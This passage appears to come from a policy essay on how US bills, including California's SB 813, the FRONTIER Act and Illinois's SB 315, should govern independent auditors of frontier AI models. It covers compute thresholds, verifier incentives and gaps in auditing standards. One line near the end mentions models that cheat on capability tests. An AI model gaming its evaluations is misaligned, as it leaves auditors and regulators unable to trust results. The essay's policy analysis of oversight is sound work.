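Lawmakers have moved away from having the government write the criteria. The January 2026 version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. The final law has no commission. In Washington, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had CAISI set the acceptable level of risk together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article by a Fathom author. The later bill instead gives a general definition and asks each verifier to propose a way of applying it.

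Fathom defends the newer design by arguing that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It wants competing verifiers who can improve their methods and are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The concern that a law would freeze a method is well founded. If a legislature in 2024 had written METR's tasks into law as the test of autonomy, developers would now have to use a suite that can barely measure their newest models.

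The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may become outdated, because the Under Secretary could raise it but has no stated power to lower it. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one at today's threshold would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years. A developer that had trained nothing larger could then fall outside the act altogether.

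Competition also has a drawback. The developer would choose and pay its verifier, as the factories did in Gujarat, and would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Fathom relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. But catastrophes are rare, so judging verifiers by outcomes is a slow way to find a bad one. If a careless verifier approved ten models that each had a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 74% chance that none caused one in three years (0.99³⁰). The government would do better to repeat a random sample of the verifiers' tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat, because this would reveal mistakes before anyone was hurt.

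Developers also have many opportunities to influence the rules, and they can send staff to every meeting, which an evaluator with 50 employees cannot do. California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It has also endorsed the three states' shared template as the basis of a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). A developer's support does not make a rule weak, and rules written without engineers would probably be worse.

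Some critics fear that regulation will favour the largest companies in another way. amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that relying on a handful of licensed assessors could cause delays that new developers cannot withstand. The FRONTIER Act's very large tier resolves most of this concern, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can pay for an assessment. But assessors are scarce, and very strict independence rules would make the shortage worse at first. The same newsletter reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a mandatory government review instead, because he thinks third-party audits alone are not enough. That would stop developers from choosing their assessors, but it would give one agency all the power and expose every result to the suspicion that CAISI met over DeepSeek.

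The case for legal requirements seems stronger for the conditions evaluators work under than for their methods. Rules against fees that depend on the result, job talks with the developer during an audit, and undisclosed limits on access come from older professions and are unlikely to become obsolete as models improve. An evaluator has much more bargaining power when the law requires developers to grant access, and granting it doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage when its rivals must do the same. Rules on how to elicit a model's capabilities or score tests on which it cheats will change roughly every year and belong in guidance that an agency can revise quickly.

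That division of labour works only if the guidance exists. SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has generally accepted very few for dangerous capabilities. AEF-1 and the levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are candidates, but Illinois has adopted neither. Unless NIST, the International Network or the evaluators themselves provide the guidance before January 2028, the first auditors will have to decide what the phrase means while under contract to the developers they audit.
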